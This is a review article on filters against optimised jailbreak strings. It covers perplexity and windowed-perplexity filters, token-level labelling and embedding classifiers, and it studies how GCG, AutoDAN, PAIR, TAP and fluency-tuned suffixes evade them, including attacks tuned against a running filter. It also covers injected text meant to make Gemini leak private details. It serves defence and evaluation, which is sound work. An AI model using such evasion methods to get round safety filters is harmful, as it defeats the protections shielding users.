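# Detecting optimised adversarial prompts with embeddings, clustering and windowed monitoring

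## Optimised attack strings and how a filter against them is judged

An optimised attack string is text that an automated search has produced to make a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have been building filters against such strings since 2023. Some filters score how improbable the wording is, some compare a prompt's content with known attacks or with an application's ordinary traffic, and others check the model's answer or group related requests. Nearly every prompt a filter sees is harmless, so how rarely it flags harmless prompts matters as much as how well it recognises attacks.

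Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and write an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. Before release, developers usually give a model refusal training, which means fine-tuning it on examples so that it refuses requests such as those for help with a crime. This training only changes the probabilities of different answers, so some other input may still make a compliant answer more likely than a refusal. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. People have written many jailbreaks by hand, but in an optimisation-based attack a program repeatedly changes a string and keeps the changes that make compliance more likely.

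### The forms an attack string takes

The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG produces an adversarial suffix, an attack string appended to the request, which itself stays readable. The search optimises for compliance, not readability, so the suffix usually looks like gibberish made of bits of words, stray punctuation and scraps of code.

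Other methods produce fluent text. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters, lists AutoDAN with GCG among the optimisation-based attacks. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts. The survey puts PAIR in a separate group because a second language model writes the attack, rewording the prompt and using the target's reply to try again. The reworded prompt may have no suffix to find and may no longer contain the request in its original words.

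These differences determine which filters can work. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rises with gibberish, and Wang and colleagues describe perplexity filters as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested their windowed perplexity filter with false alarms limited to 1%. It caught every prompt from one suffix attack on three of four models, but at best an average of 17% across twelve attack families, many of them fluent.

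### Embeddings and hidden states

Fluent attacks push designers towards filters that work on content, and for that a text has to become numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text; the model that produces it places texts with similar content close together. A language model also computes lists of numbers for its own use, at every layer and for every token. These are its hidden states, and a filter can treat one of them as an embedding. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

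cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about baking bread has the embedding (4, 3), a question about sourdough has (3, 4), and a request to repair a Python script has (3, −4). Each has length 5. The two baking questions have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The bread question and the Python request have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so they are at right angles. Doubling the first embedding to (8, 6) would change neither result, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. A filter for a baking assistant could flag any prompt with a low similarity to its usual questions. It would also flag the Python request, which is harmless but unusual for that application.

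Hidden states can also be used to study why some suffixes work better than others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each found by a search against a single request. They paired the suffixes with 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20–60%. They call this success rate across requests a suffix's universality.

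They traced the effect to the link between the suffix and the template tokens, a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's answer that mark the change of speaker. This link runs through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers cut it, the jailbreaks consistently failed. They also measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the contribution of the harmful request shrank. Across 350 suffixes, the suffix's contribution at one middle-to-late layer correlated moderately with its universality (rank correlation 0.55), and the relationship also appeared among attempts that ended in a refusal.

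The measurement takes one pass through the model and needs no output, so a filter with access to the model's internals could in principle make it before the model starts to answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a mitigation rather than a detector. It damps the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. On test sets where GCG had succeeded 60% of the time, the mitigation cut success to between 9% and 24% on three models, and it lowered scores on two tests of general usefulness by about two percentage points or less. No one has measured how many harmless prompts an alarm built on the same signal would flag, or how it would respond to whole-prompt rewriting.

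A suffix can also hide a request from a detector that uses hidden states. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-3-8B, it flagged 96.9% of 850 different harmful requests without suffixes, but only 0.7% when the same requests carried suffixes from a random-search attack. On Mistral-7B, it caught nearly all of the requests with or without the suffixes.

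### Where a filter can sit

Wang and colleagues set out the trade-offs between filtering before, during and after generation. Checking the incoming prompt avoids running the model on an attack, but a well-disguised request may pass because the check uses only the prompt. A check during generation can use hidden states or gradients, which aren't available to outsiders who reach the model only through a public interface. Checking the answer can catch harmful content however the attacker obtained it, but usually adds delay because the check has to wait for the text. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) adds defences that change the model or the text instead of flagging attacks, such as safety training, rewriting the prompt, or revising the answer.

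Most of these filters are stateless. As Shire and Kim (2026) describe in *PIDS-Bench*, the detector typically receives one input string, returns a verdict, and keeps nothing from one request to the next. A stateful filter also uses earlier requests, so it can observe an attacker's search, which may involve sending many near-copies of a prompt before one succeeds. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) examines stateful defences that group similar requests.

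### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every filter produces a score, and an operator has to choose a threshold above which the filter flags a prompt. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags at that threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Operators commonly run the filter on a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% or 5% of them exceed. That percentage is called the false-positive budget.

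AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers like it because they don't have to choose a threshold, but an operator does, and a filter with a good AUROC can still be useless. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against the random-search suffix attack, yet caught only 0.2% of the attack prompts when the false-positive rate was capped at 5%. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but nearly all fell below the threshold. On Llama-2, the scores were so close together that recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

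A filter's false-positive rate, like its recall, depends on the prompts chosen to test it. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give a 5% rate on a tidy collection of written instructions, but on real users' prompts the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Shire and Kim saw something similar with detectors of prompt injection, a related attack in which planted text tries to override an application's instructions. Their best detector was almost perfect on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. In *BELLS-O* (2026), every dedicated jailbreak detector tested flagged more than 25% of harmless prompts written in the form of jailbreaks. The last two studies used deliberately hard cases, so they do not estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary use, but they do show whose harmless prompts are likely to be flagged,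 such as those of security staff and people who write elaborate prompts for innocent reasons.

### When attacks are rare

People who review flagged prompts also need to know the filter's precision, which is the share of flags that are right. Precision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are attacks, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so its precision is about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the same filter's precision is about 99%. The table includes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which many papers report as their main result.

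| Measure | 1,000 attacks, 999,000 harmless prompts | 1,000 attacks, 1,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| True alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 10 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Better recall barely helps here. If a filter caught all 1,000 attacks at the same false-positive rate, still only 9% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% at 90% recall would raise precision to 47%. This is why *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports recall at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%, and *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) argues that once recall is high, attention should move to false positives. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits the point to a paper on detecting network intrusions that Stefan Axelsson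 published in 2000.

Recent tests confirm this arithmetic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. Scores that depend on precision are higher when most cases are attacks, as in *From Detection to Decision* (2026), where attacks made up 88.2% of the test set. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate in that test ranged from only 0.9% to 12.5% across the methods. Operators can raise the base rate by running checks only at high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests for fraud with synthetic media.

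Unlike these measures, the attack success rate records whether anyone obtained a harmful answer. It is the share of attempted harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. With a filter in place, an attack succeeds only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model produces the harmful content. Low recall would matter less if most of the missed attacks failed to work on the model anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) checked this for two production detectors of prompt injection. Against an undefended model, the attacks the detectors missed worked 39–44% of the time, and the attacks they caught worked 37–46% of the time.

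Attack success rates are hard to compare between papers, according to *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 272 studies and ran many attacks under one protocol. On five open models without a defence, AutoDAN succeeded 60.9% of the time and the review's configuration of GCG 8.2%. Harmful requests with no attack succeeded 36% of the time, so adding GCG suffixes in this set-up reduced harmful answers overall. Measured success also depends on which prompt the judge sees with the answer. Hong and colleagues took saved answers from an attack that disguises the request and had one automated classifier judge them twice. It marked 83–94% of them harmful when given the attack prompt, and 3–18% when given the original request.

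A success rate also applies only to the kind of attacker it was measured against. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors with published jailbreaks that nobody had tuned against them, and these were enough to expose the gaps in recall. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or tunes with the defence in mind, is a harder test, and a filter that scores well on a fixed set of old strings may still fail it.

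## 2023 to 2025: Perplexity filters over whole prompts and over windows

GCG suffixes look nothing like ordinary writing, so the first filters against them tested for improbable text. By September 2023, two months after GCG appeared, two groups had found that perplexity separates its suffixes from normal prompts very well. Both also found that plenty of harmless text has high perplexity, which has been a problem for these filters ever since. In October, a new search method produced readable suffixes with lower perplexity than most ordinary prompts, which made them hard for such filters to catch.

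### From token probabilities to a score

A language model reads text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it received. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 has a surprise of about 8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. In the notation of the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a text *W* of *n* tokens has

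PPL(*W*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁) )

The exponential converts the average into an effective number of choices. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Some papers omit the exponential and report log-perplexity. This ranks prompts in the same order, so a filter flags the same prompts once its threshold is converted to the log scale.

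The perplexity score depends on the scoring model as well as the text. A defender can score prompts with the protected model or with a separate one, which may be far smaller. Using the protected model may add almost no computation, because it already computes the token probabilities when it processes the prompt.

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide an adversarial suffix. Suppose a request has 80 tokens with an average surprise of 3, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix with an average surprise of 8. The request alone has a perplexity of *e*³, or about 20, and the suffix alone has a perplexity of *e*⁸, or about 2,981. The average surprise over the whole prompt is (80 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 100 = 4, so its perplexity is *e*⁴, or about 55, and many harmless prompts score higher than that.

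### What a window adds, and how long it should be

A filter doesn't know where a suffix starts, or whether there is one. A windowed filter gets round this by scoring every short stretch of the prompt and keeping the highest score. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, define it for a window of *W* tokens as

MaxPPL(*p*) = max over *t* of exp( (1/*W*) Σ surprise(*pₜ*₊*ᵢ*) ), with *i* running from 0 to *W* − 1

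Their window moves along one token at a time. An earlier version cut the prompt into fixed chunks, which could split a suffix. If a ten-token suffix falls half in one ten-token chunk and half in the next, with the same surprises as before, the average surprise in each chunk is 5.5, for a perplexity of about 245. A sliding window eventually covers exactly the suffix, where the perplexity is 2,981.

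Window length matters for a similar reason. The table gives the highest window score for three invented 100-token prompts. Surprise is 3 for ordinary tokens and 8 for suffix tokens, and the harmless prompt contains one very rare word with a surprise of 14.

| Window length | 20-token suffix | 5-token suffix | Harmless, one rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2,981 | 2,981 | 4,915 |
| 5 tokens | 2,981 | 2,981 | 181 |
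| 10 tokens | 2,981 | 245 | 60 |
| 20 tokens | 2,981 | 70 | 35 |
| Whole prompt | 55 | 26 | 22 |

With a two-token window, the rare word scores higher than either attack, so any threshold that catches either attack also flags the harmless prompt. Longer windows reduce the rare word's effect on the score, but they also dilute any suffix shorter than the window. The five-token window looks ideal here only because the harmless prompt has a single odd token. Real prompts contain web addresses, product codes, formulas and lists of foreign names, which can be improbable for ten or twenty tokens in a row.

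Taking the maximum over windows also makes false alarms more likely for long prompts than for short ones. A 1,000-token prompt contains 991 sliding windows of ten tokens, and one unusual window is enough to trigger an alarm. The operator therefore has to set the threshold higher than for a whole-prompt average.

### The 2023 tests on gibberish suffixes

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG with its default settings on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and collected 1,407 attack prompts. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including reading-comprehension questions, programming requests and people's conversations with GPT-4. Attacks made up less than 1% of the mix, which is closer to real traffic than a balanced test set. They measured the perplexity of every prompt with GPT-2, a small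 OpenAI model from 2019. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them exceeded 200, except some that still ended in the row of exclamation marks GCG starts its search with. The researchers did not count those as attacks.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, which give the model little context to predict from. Code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols and languages other than English also raised perplexity. A filter using perplexity alone would have blocked many of these ordinary prompts.

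Alon and Kamfonas noticed that they could use length to distinguish GCG prompts from harmless prompts with very high perplexity. A GCG prompt contains a complete request followed by a suffix, so it can't be very short, whereas most of these harmless prompts were. They trained a classifier on only perplexity and length in tokens, using LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They judged it by F2, which is like F1 but gives recall more weight than precision. On the test set, the classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best single perplexity threshold, about 1,000.

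The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was like that of normal text. Without the hand-written prompts, its F2 was 99.1%. Working backwards from these scores suggests about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. That rate would be excellent even where attacks are rare, but the test was easy because the attacks all came from one program at its default settings and the harmless prompts came from the same collections as the training data.

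In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared a whole-prompt perplexity filter with a windowed one. They attacked five open chat models with 20-token GCG suffixes. The windowed filter split each prompt into ten-token chunks and flagged the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeded the threshold. They set the threshold to the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Without a suffix, those requests would therefore always pass, and the model's refusal training would have to deal with them.

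The windowed filter let through 0% of the strings from the ordinary GCG search on all five models, and the whole-prompt filter let through 1% on one model and 0% on the others. On harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on one model to 16.2% on another. Setting the threshold on harmful requests may explain some of that range, because it doesn't limit the false-positive rate.

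Jain and colleagues described this as dropping about one harmless prompt in ten, which they called untenable. With one attack per thousand prompts, a filter with perfect recall and an 8.9% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 1%. Jain and colleagues thought the filter would be more useful as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts to other defences, or as one signal among several in a search for malicious users.

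They then tested an attacker who knows about the filter by adding a low-perplexity goal to the GCG search. Almost all the resulting strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A prompt can contain a few very improbable tokens and still have low average perplexity if the rest are predictable enough, but a short window leaves much less room for them. Not all of the 20% were working jailbreaks. At the setting that produced this figure, the attack succeeded about as often as the harmful requests did with no suffix, and it succeeded less often when the researchers put more weight on low perplexity.

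String length also made a difference. With a ten-token window, 17% of the 20-token fluency-tuned strings passed, compared with 32% of the ten-token strings and 27% of the five-token strings. The ten-token strings had the highest compliance rate too, at 52%, compared with 32% for the 20-token strings and 34% for the five-token strings. The ten-token window gave the best average results across the three string lengths, out of tested windows of between two and 20 tokens.

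Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that filters might hold up better for text than they had for images, where attackers had broken every detector of this kind. They reasoned that searching over words is slow and that existing search programs couldn't satisfy two goals at once. They acknowledged that better search programs than those of 2023 might overturn this conclusion.

### Labelling single tokens

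A window still gives one verdict for the whole prompt. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, wanted to know which tokens belonged to the attack, without choosing a window length in advance. Their detector gives each token a label *c*, 0 for ordinary and 1 for suspicious, and picks the set of labels that minimises

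Σ [ (1 − *cᵢ*) *sᵢ* + *cᵢ* *g* ] + λ Σ |*cᵢ*₊₁ − *cᵢ*| + μ Σ *cᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the token's surprise under the language model, and *g* is the surprise it would have if it were drawn at random from all printable tokens. The first sum compares how well the language model and random drawing explain each token. The second adds a penalty λ each time the label changes between neighbouring tokens, which favours unbroken runs. The last makes suspicious labels more or less likely overall.

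With 50,000 printable tokens, *g* is about 10.8. Hu and colleagues set λ to 20 and μ to −1 by default, so labelling a token suspicious adds 9.8 to the total being minimised, instead of the token's own surprise. For a rare name in the middle of a sentence, with a surprise of 18, the suspicious label lowers the total by 8.2. But the label has to change twice, which adds a penalty of 40, so the name stays labelled ordinary. For a 20-token suffix with a surprise of 12 per token, the label lowers the total by 2.2 per token, or 44 in all. The suffix runs to the end of the prompt, so the label changes only once, for a penalty of 20, and the detector flags the suffix. If every suffix token had a surprise of 8, as in the earlier example, the detector would flag none of them at these settings. The detector finds text about as improbable as random tokens, which GCG usually produces.

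A second version of the method gives each token and the whole prompt a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Both versions take time proportional to the prompt's length, and with the smallest GPT-2 model they run on an ordinary CPU in under a gigabyte of memory.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. Both of its versions classified every prompt correctly with all eight scoring models. Token-level F1 was about 0.94 with the smallest GPT-2 at the default settings and reached 0.999 with a version of Llama 2 and tuned settings.

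These scores are weak evidence about false alarms. The prompts without suffixes came from the same source as the attacked ones and were plain English sentences, without the code, formulas or short fragments that had caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. Even for plain English prompts, zero errors in 107 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3%. The method's main advantage is that it can show which part of a prompt is suspicious, so a reviewer can see at once whether a suffix or a line of code caused the alarm. Hu and colleagues stated its two assumptions, that attack text has high perplexity and that it comes in unbroken runs.

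### Suffixes that people can read

The first of those assumptions was already failing by the time they published. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2023) presented a search that produces readable suffixes. This method is separate from the genetic-algorithm attack of the same name.

They set up the filter in a way that favoured the defender. It used Vicuna-13B to score the suffix alone, as though the defender already knew where it began, so the rest of the prompt couldn't dilute the score. They set the threshold at a perplexity of 884, accepting a false-positive rate of 10% on more than 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

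On Vicuna-7B, GCG suffixes succeeded on 96.4% of new requests without the filter and on none with it. The filter cut the success rate of GCG with a fluency goal from 86.9% to 21.1%, close to the pass rate that Jain and colleagues had found for their windowed filter. AutoDAN succeeded 88% of the time with or without the filter. These success rates are somewhat too high because the test counted any answer that didn't open with a known refusal phrase as a success. A manual check put the overestimate on this model at about 10%, but this affects the comparison between attacks much less.

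AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, while the median ordinary prompt scored 126. A filter threshold low enough to catch the suffixes would also flag well over half of ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues calculated that the filter would need a false-positive rate above 90% to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%.

Their results on two other models also weaken the earlier study's reassuring findings. After filtering, GCG with a fluency goal still had a success rate of 69.6% on Guanaco-7B and 78.7% on Pythia-12B. Both models were easier to jailbreak, which left the search more freedom to keep its text fluent. So the difficulty that Jain and colleagues observed was partly due to the target model's resistance to jailbreaks.

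In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using readable suffixes from a different search that needs much less compute. They attacked 13 open models with the AdvBench requests and counted a request as jailbroken if any of eight suffixes worked. Their filter measured perplexity over the whole prompt and blocked any prompt above 1,000, the single threshold that had worked best for Alon and Kamfonas. The filter reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but that of the readable suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

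The success rate for a third group, suffixes of random characters followed by a stock phrase, fell only from 54.4% to 52.7%. The random characters sampled had a perplexity of 871, against a median of 29,885 for GCG and 23 for the readable suffixes. A threshold chosen to catch GCG can therefore miss text that a person would find odd. The results also depended on the scoring model. With GPT-2 scoring, GCG kept a 13.9% success rate instead of 1.0%, while the readable suffixes stayed at about 76%.

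Li and Liu did not test a windowed filter or Alon and Kamfonas's classifier that uses both perplexity and prompt length. They suggest that scoring the suffix on its own might improve detection somewhat, though Zhu and colleagues had tried something similar against AutoDAN without success. Li and Liu also tested a filter on the model's answers, which did much better and sharply reduced the success of all three kinds of suffix.

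The most recent result concerns jailbreaks that rely on meaning and contain no odd text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of such attacks at any of five thresholds. In 346 of the records (11.5%), the jailbreak had worked on the model. The paper treats this as a failure of deployment more than of design, since the detector works against the attacks it was built for. That seems fair to the people who proposed these filters, because Alon and Kamfonas had reported the same weakness against hand-written jailbreaks in the summer of 2023.

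### Readable text with a spike in it

Some readable attacks wrap the harmful request in a long story or a page of instructions. Most of that text is highly predictable, but short stretches may not be. Suppose such a prompt has 990 tokens with an average surprise of 2.5 and a ten-token stretch with an average surprise of 8. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 13, which looks normal, but a ten-token window over the stretch has a perplexity of 2,981.

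Mura and colleagues tested whether real attacks leave such spikes. They used their sliding window with a length of ten, set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts exceeded it, and attacked 13 open models with 159 harmful requests. The success rates of GCG and the genetic-algorithm AutoDAN fell to zero on every model, although a filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt would tend to let AutoDAN through. PAIR and its close relative TAP lost most, but not all, of their success. Mura and colleagues' own attack, which makes small changes of wording and adds little length, lost hardly any. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded on two of the models.

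| Attack | Vicuna-13B, no filter | Vicuna-13B, filter | Qwen-7B, no filter | Qwen-7B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 34.0% | 34.0% | 43.4% | 42.8% |
| GCG | 89.9% | 0% | 79.3% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 89.3% | 0% | 61.6% | 0% |
| PAIR | 66.0% | 18.9% | 56.6% | 18.9% |
| TAP | 70.0% | 14.5% | 69.8% | 20.1% |
| LatentBreak | 74.8% | 66.7% | 87.4% | 83.7% |

In the first row, where no attack was used, these two models answered between a third and a half of the harmful requests, and the filter let nearly all of those through. With the filter in place, an attacker who used PAIR or TAP would have succeeded less often than one who sent the requests unchanged.

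This result is much better than that of the windowed filter of Tehabsim and colleagues, which missed most attacks, but the two studies used different attacks and different harmless text. Mura and colleagues drew their 600 harmless prompts from three collections used for training chat models, which tend to be tidier than what people type. Tidy prompts allow a lower threshold, which catches more attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, only three of the 600 prompts lay above the threshold, so a few more or fewer unusual prompts would have moved it. Mura and colleagues were also introducing a new attack, which gave them a reason to show older ones failing. Still, the difference between filtering a long template by its average and by its worst ten tokens is large and doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

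A spike by itself is weak evidence, because a surname or part number can cause one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, instead use change-point detection to look for a shift that persists from token to token.

### Google's tests on Gemini

The tests described so far used open models, many of them small. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google DeepMind's tests of perplexity filters on its own commercial models. They study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the model reads for a user, such as an email or a calendar entry. The planted text in these tests was meant to make Gemini send out private details, such as a passport number. The filter therefore scored the retrieved text rather than the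 user's own message.

One of the attacks, Beam Search, ends in a string of unreadable tokens, as GCG does. In one configuration on Gemini 1.5, the filter detected 75% of these texts with no false alarms on a set of harmless emails. In another, it detected 68% at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected 90% of texts that the researchers had first optimised on a smaller open model. A window of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The filter performed poorly against Actor Critic, in which one model writes readable instructions and another criticises them. Shi and colleagues warn that there may be no single threshold or window length that suits every topic, since retrieved text often contains code, web addresses or mathematics.

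As in the earlier results, the filters caught most unreadable strings and missed most readable ones. The tests on Gemini 2.0 gave quite different results. The researchers set the filter's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and measured how often the best text from each attack both succeeded and escaped the filter. They measured this separately for texts found against the undefended model and texts found while the filter was running.

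| Attack | Undefended model | Filter, text found without it | Filter, text found against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable ending) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The filter made almost no difference to the best Beam Search text, even though that attack produces the kind of string the filter should catch. This is probably partly because the two tests counted different things. A detection rate describes the average text, but an attacker needs only one that works, and can send it to many people. If a filter catches 90% of an attacker's strings and the attacker has ten to choose from, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%, assuming the misses are independent. The planted texts also opened with readable instructions, which would lower a perplexity score taken over the whole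 text.

For Beam Search and TAP, the texts found with the filter running did worse than those found without it. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter gives the search a poor signal, which leads to weaker text. This does little to help a defender, because an attacker can run the search against an undefended copy of the model and use whichever text works best. In these tests, using the best text gave every attack a success rate of at least 75%.

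## From 2024: Classifiers over the embeddings of incoming prompts

Perplexity filters miss readable attacks because they measure only how unusual the wording is, not what it means. From 2024, several groups tried filtering on content by embedding each incoming prompt and training a small classifier on the embeddings to tell attacks from harmless prompts. These classifiers caught most of the hand-written jailbreaks that resembled their training data but did much worse on prompts from other sources. Few of the tests included optimised attack strings.

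### From a prompt to a verdict

Developers often leave the embedding model unchanged and train only the classifier on top of it, so retraining takes little compute when new attacks appear. The filter also works without access to the model it protects.

Logistic regression is the simplest of the usual classifiers. It multiplies each number in the embedding *z* by a learned weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

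*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Suppose an embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the weights are (5, −2) and the constant is −1. The total is 3 − 1.6 − 1 = 0.4, which gives a score of about 0.6. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this prompt, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would let it through. Logistic regression can only produce a flat boundary between attacks and harmless prompts. A random forest can produce a more irregular one, because it averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost's, are built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks can also produce curved boundaries.

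A filter can also work without a trained classifier. In nearest-neighbour lookup, the operator stores the embeddings of known attacks and known harmless prompts in a vector database, which finds the stored embeddings closest to that of a new prompt. The filter can score the prompt by averaging its neighbours' labels, with +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless prompt, so seven attacks among the ten nearest neighbours give a score of 0.4. The operator can add a new attack to the store immediately, but a new kind of attack may have no close neighbours there. Some stores hold only attacks, while other detectors are fitted only to harmless traffic.

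Prototypes are a compressed form of lookup. The developer groups the embeddings of each class into a few clusters and keeps only the centre of each cluster. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, measure the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from a prompt to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and to the nearest harmless one, *d*ᵦ. The score is

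*p* = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / [exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*ᵦ/*T*)]

If the distances are 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 0.95 when *T* is 0.1 and 0.57 when *T* is 1. Lowering *T* makes the score more extreme but doesn't change which prototype is nearer.

### Half a million prompts

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, took prompts from six public collections. Removing duplicates left 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% were malicious. One collection had supplied 97% of the prompts before duplicates were removed, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. They embedded every prompt with three models: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers per prompt, and the open models gte-large (1,024) and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (384).

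Ayub and Majumdar first looked for a visible boundary by reducing the embeddings to two dimensions with three methods. None of the plots showed a clear separation between malicious and harmless prompts. However, prompts that overlap in the plots may lie apart in the full space, because two dimensions kept only 24–27% of the variation in the one method where the loss could be measured. Ayub and Majumdar took the overlap as a sign that tree-based classifiers would work better than a flat boundary, and the AUROC scores on a held-out fifth of the data supported this.

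| Embedding model | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| gte-large | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

The choice of classifier affected AUROC more than the choice of embedding model. Replacing logistic regression with a random forest raised AUROC by about 0.12, while the best embedding model beat the worst by less than 0.04.

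The best forest also had a precision, recall and F1 of about 0.87, which seem too high for an AUROC of 0.764. The figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over both classes, weighted by the number of prompts in each, and if the AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. In that case, the forest caught about 56% of attacks and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 2% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

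Their comparison with four public detectors is similarly puzzling. One detector had a precision of 0.762 and a recall of 0.988, but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the precision and recall measured how well it found attacks, its AUROC would be at least 0.89, because so few of the prompts were attacks. The precision is close to the share of harmless prompts in the data, so these scores probably measure how well the detector recognised harmless prompts. The forest's lead over this detector in F1, 0.868 to 0.860, therefore means little.

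### NVIDIA's comparison of methods

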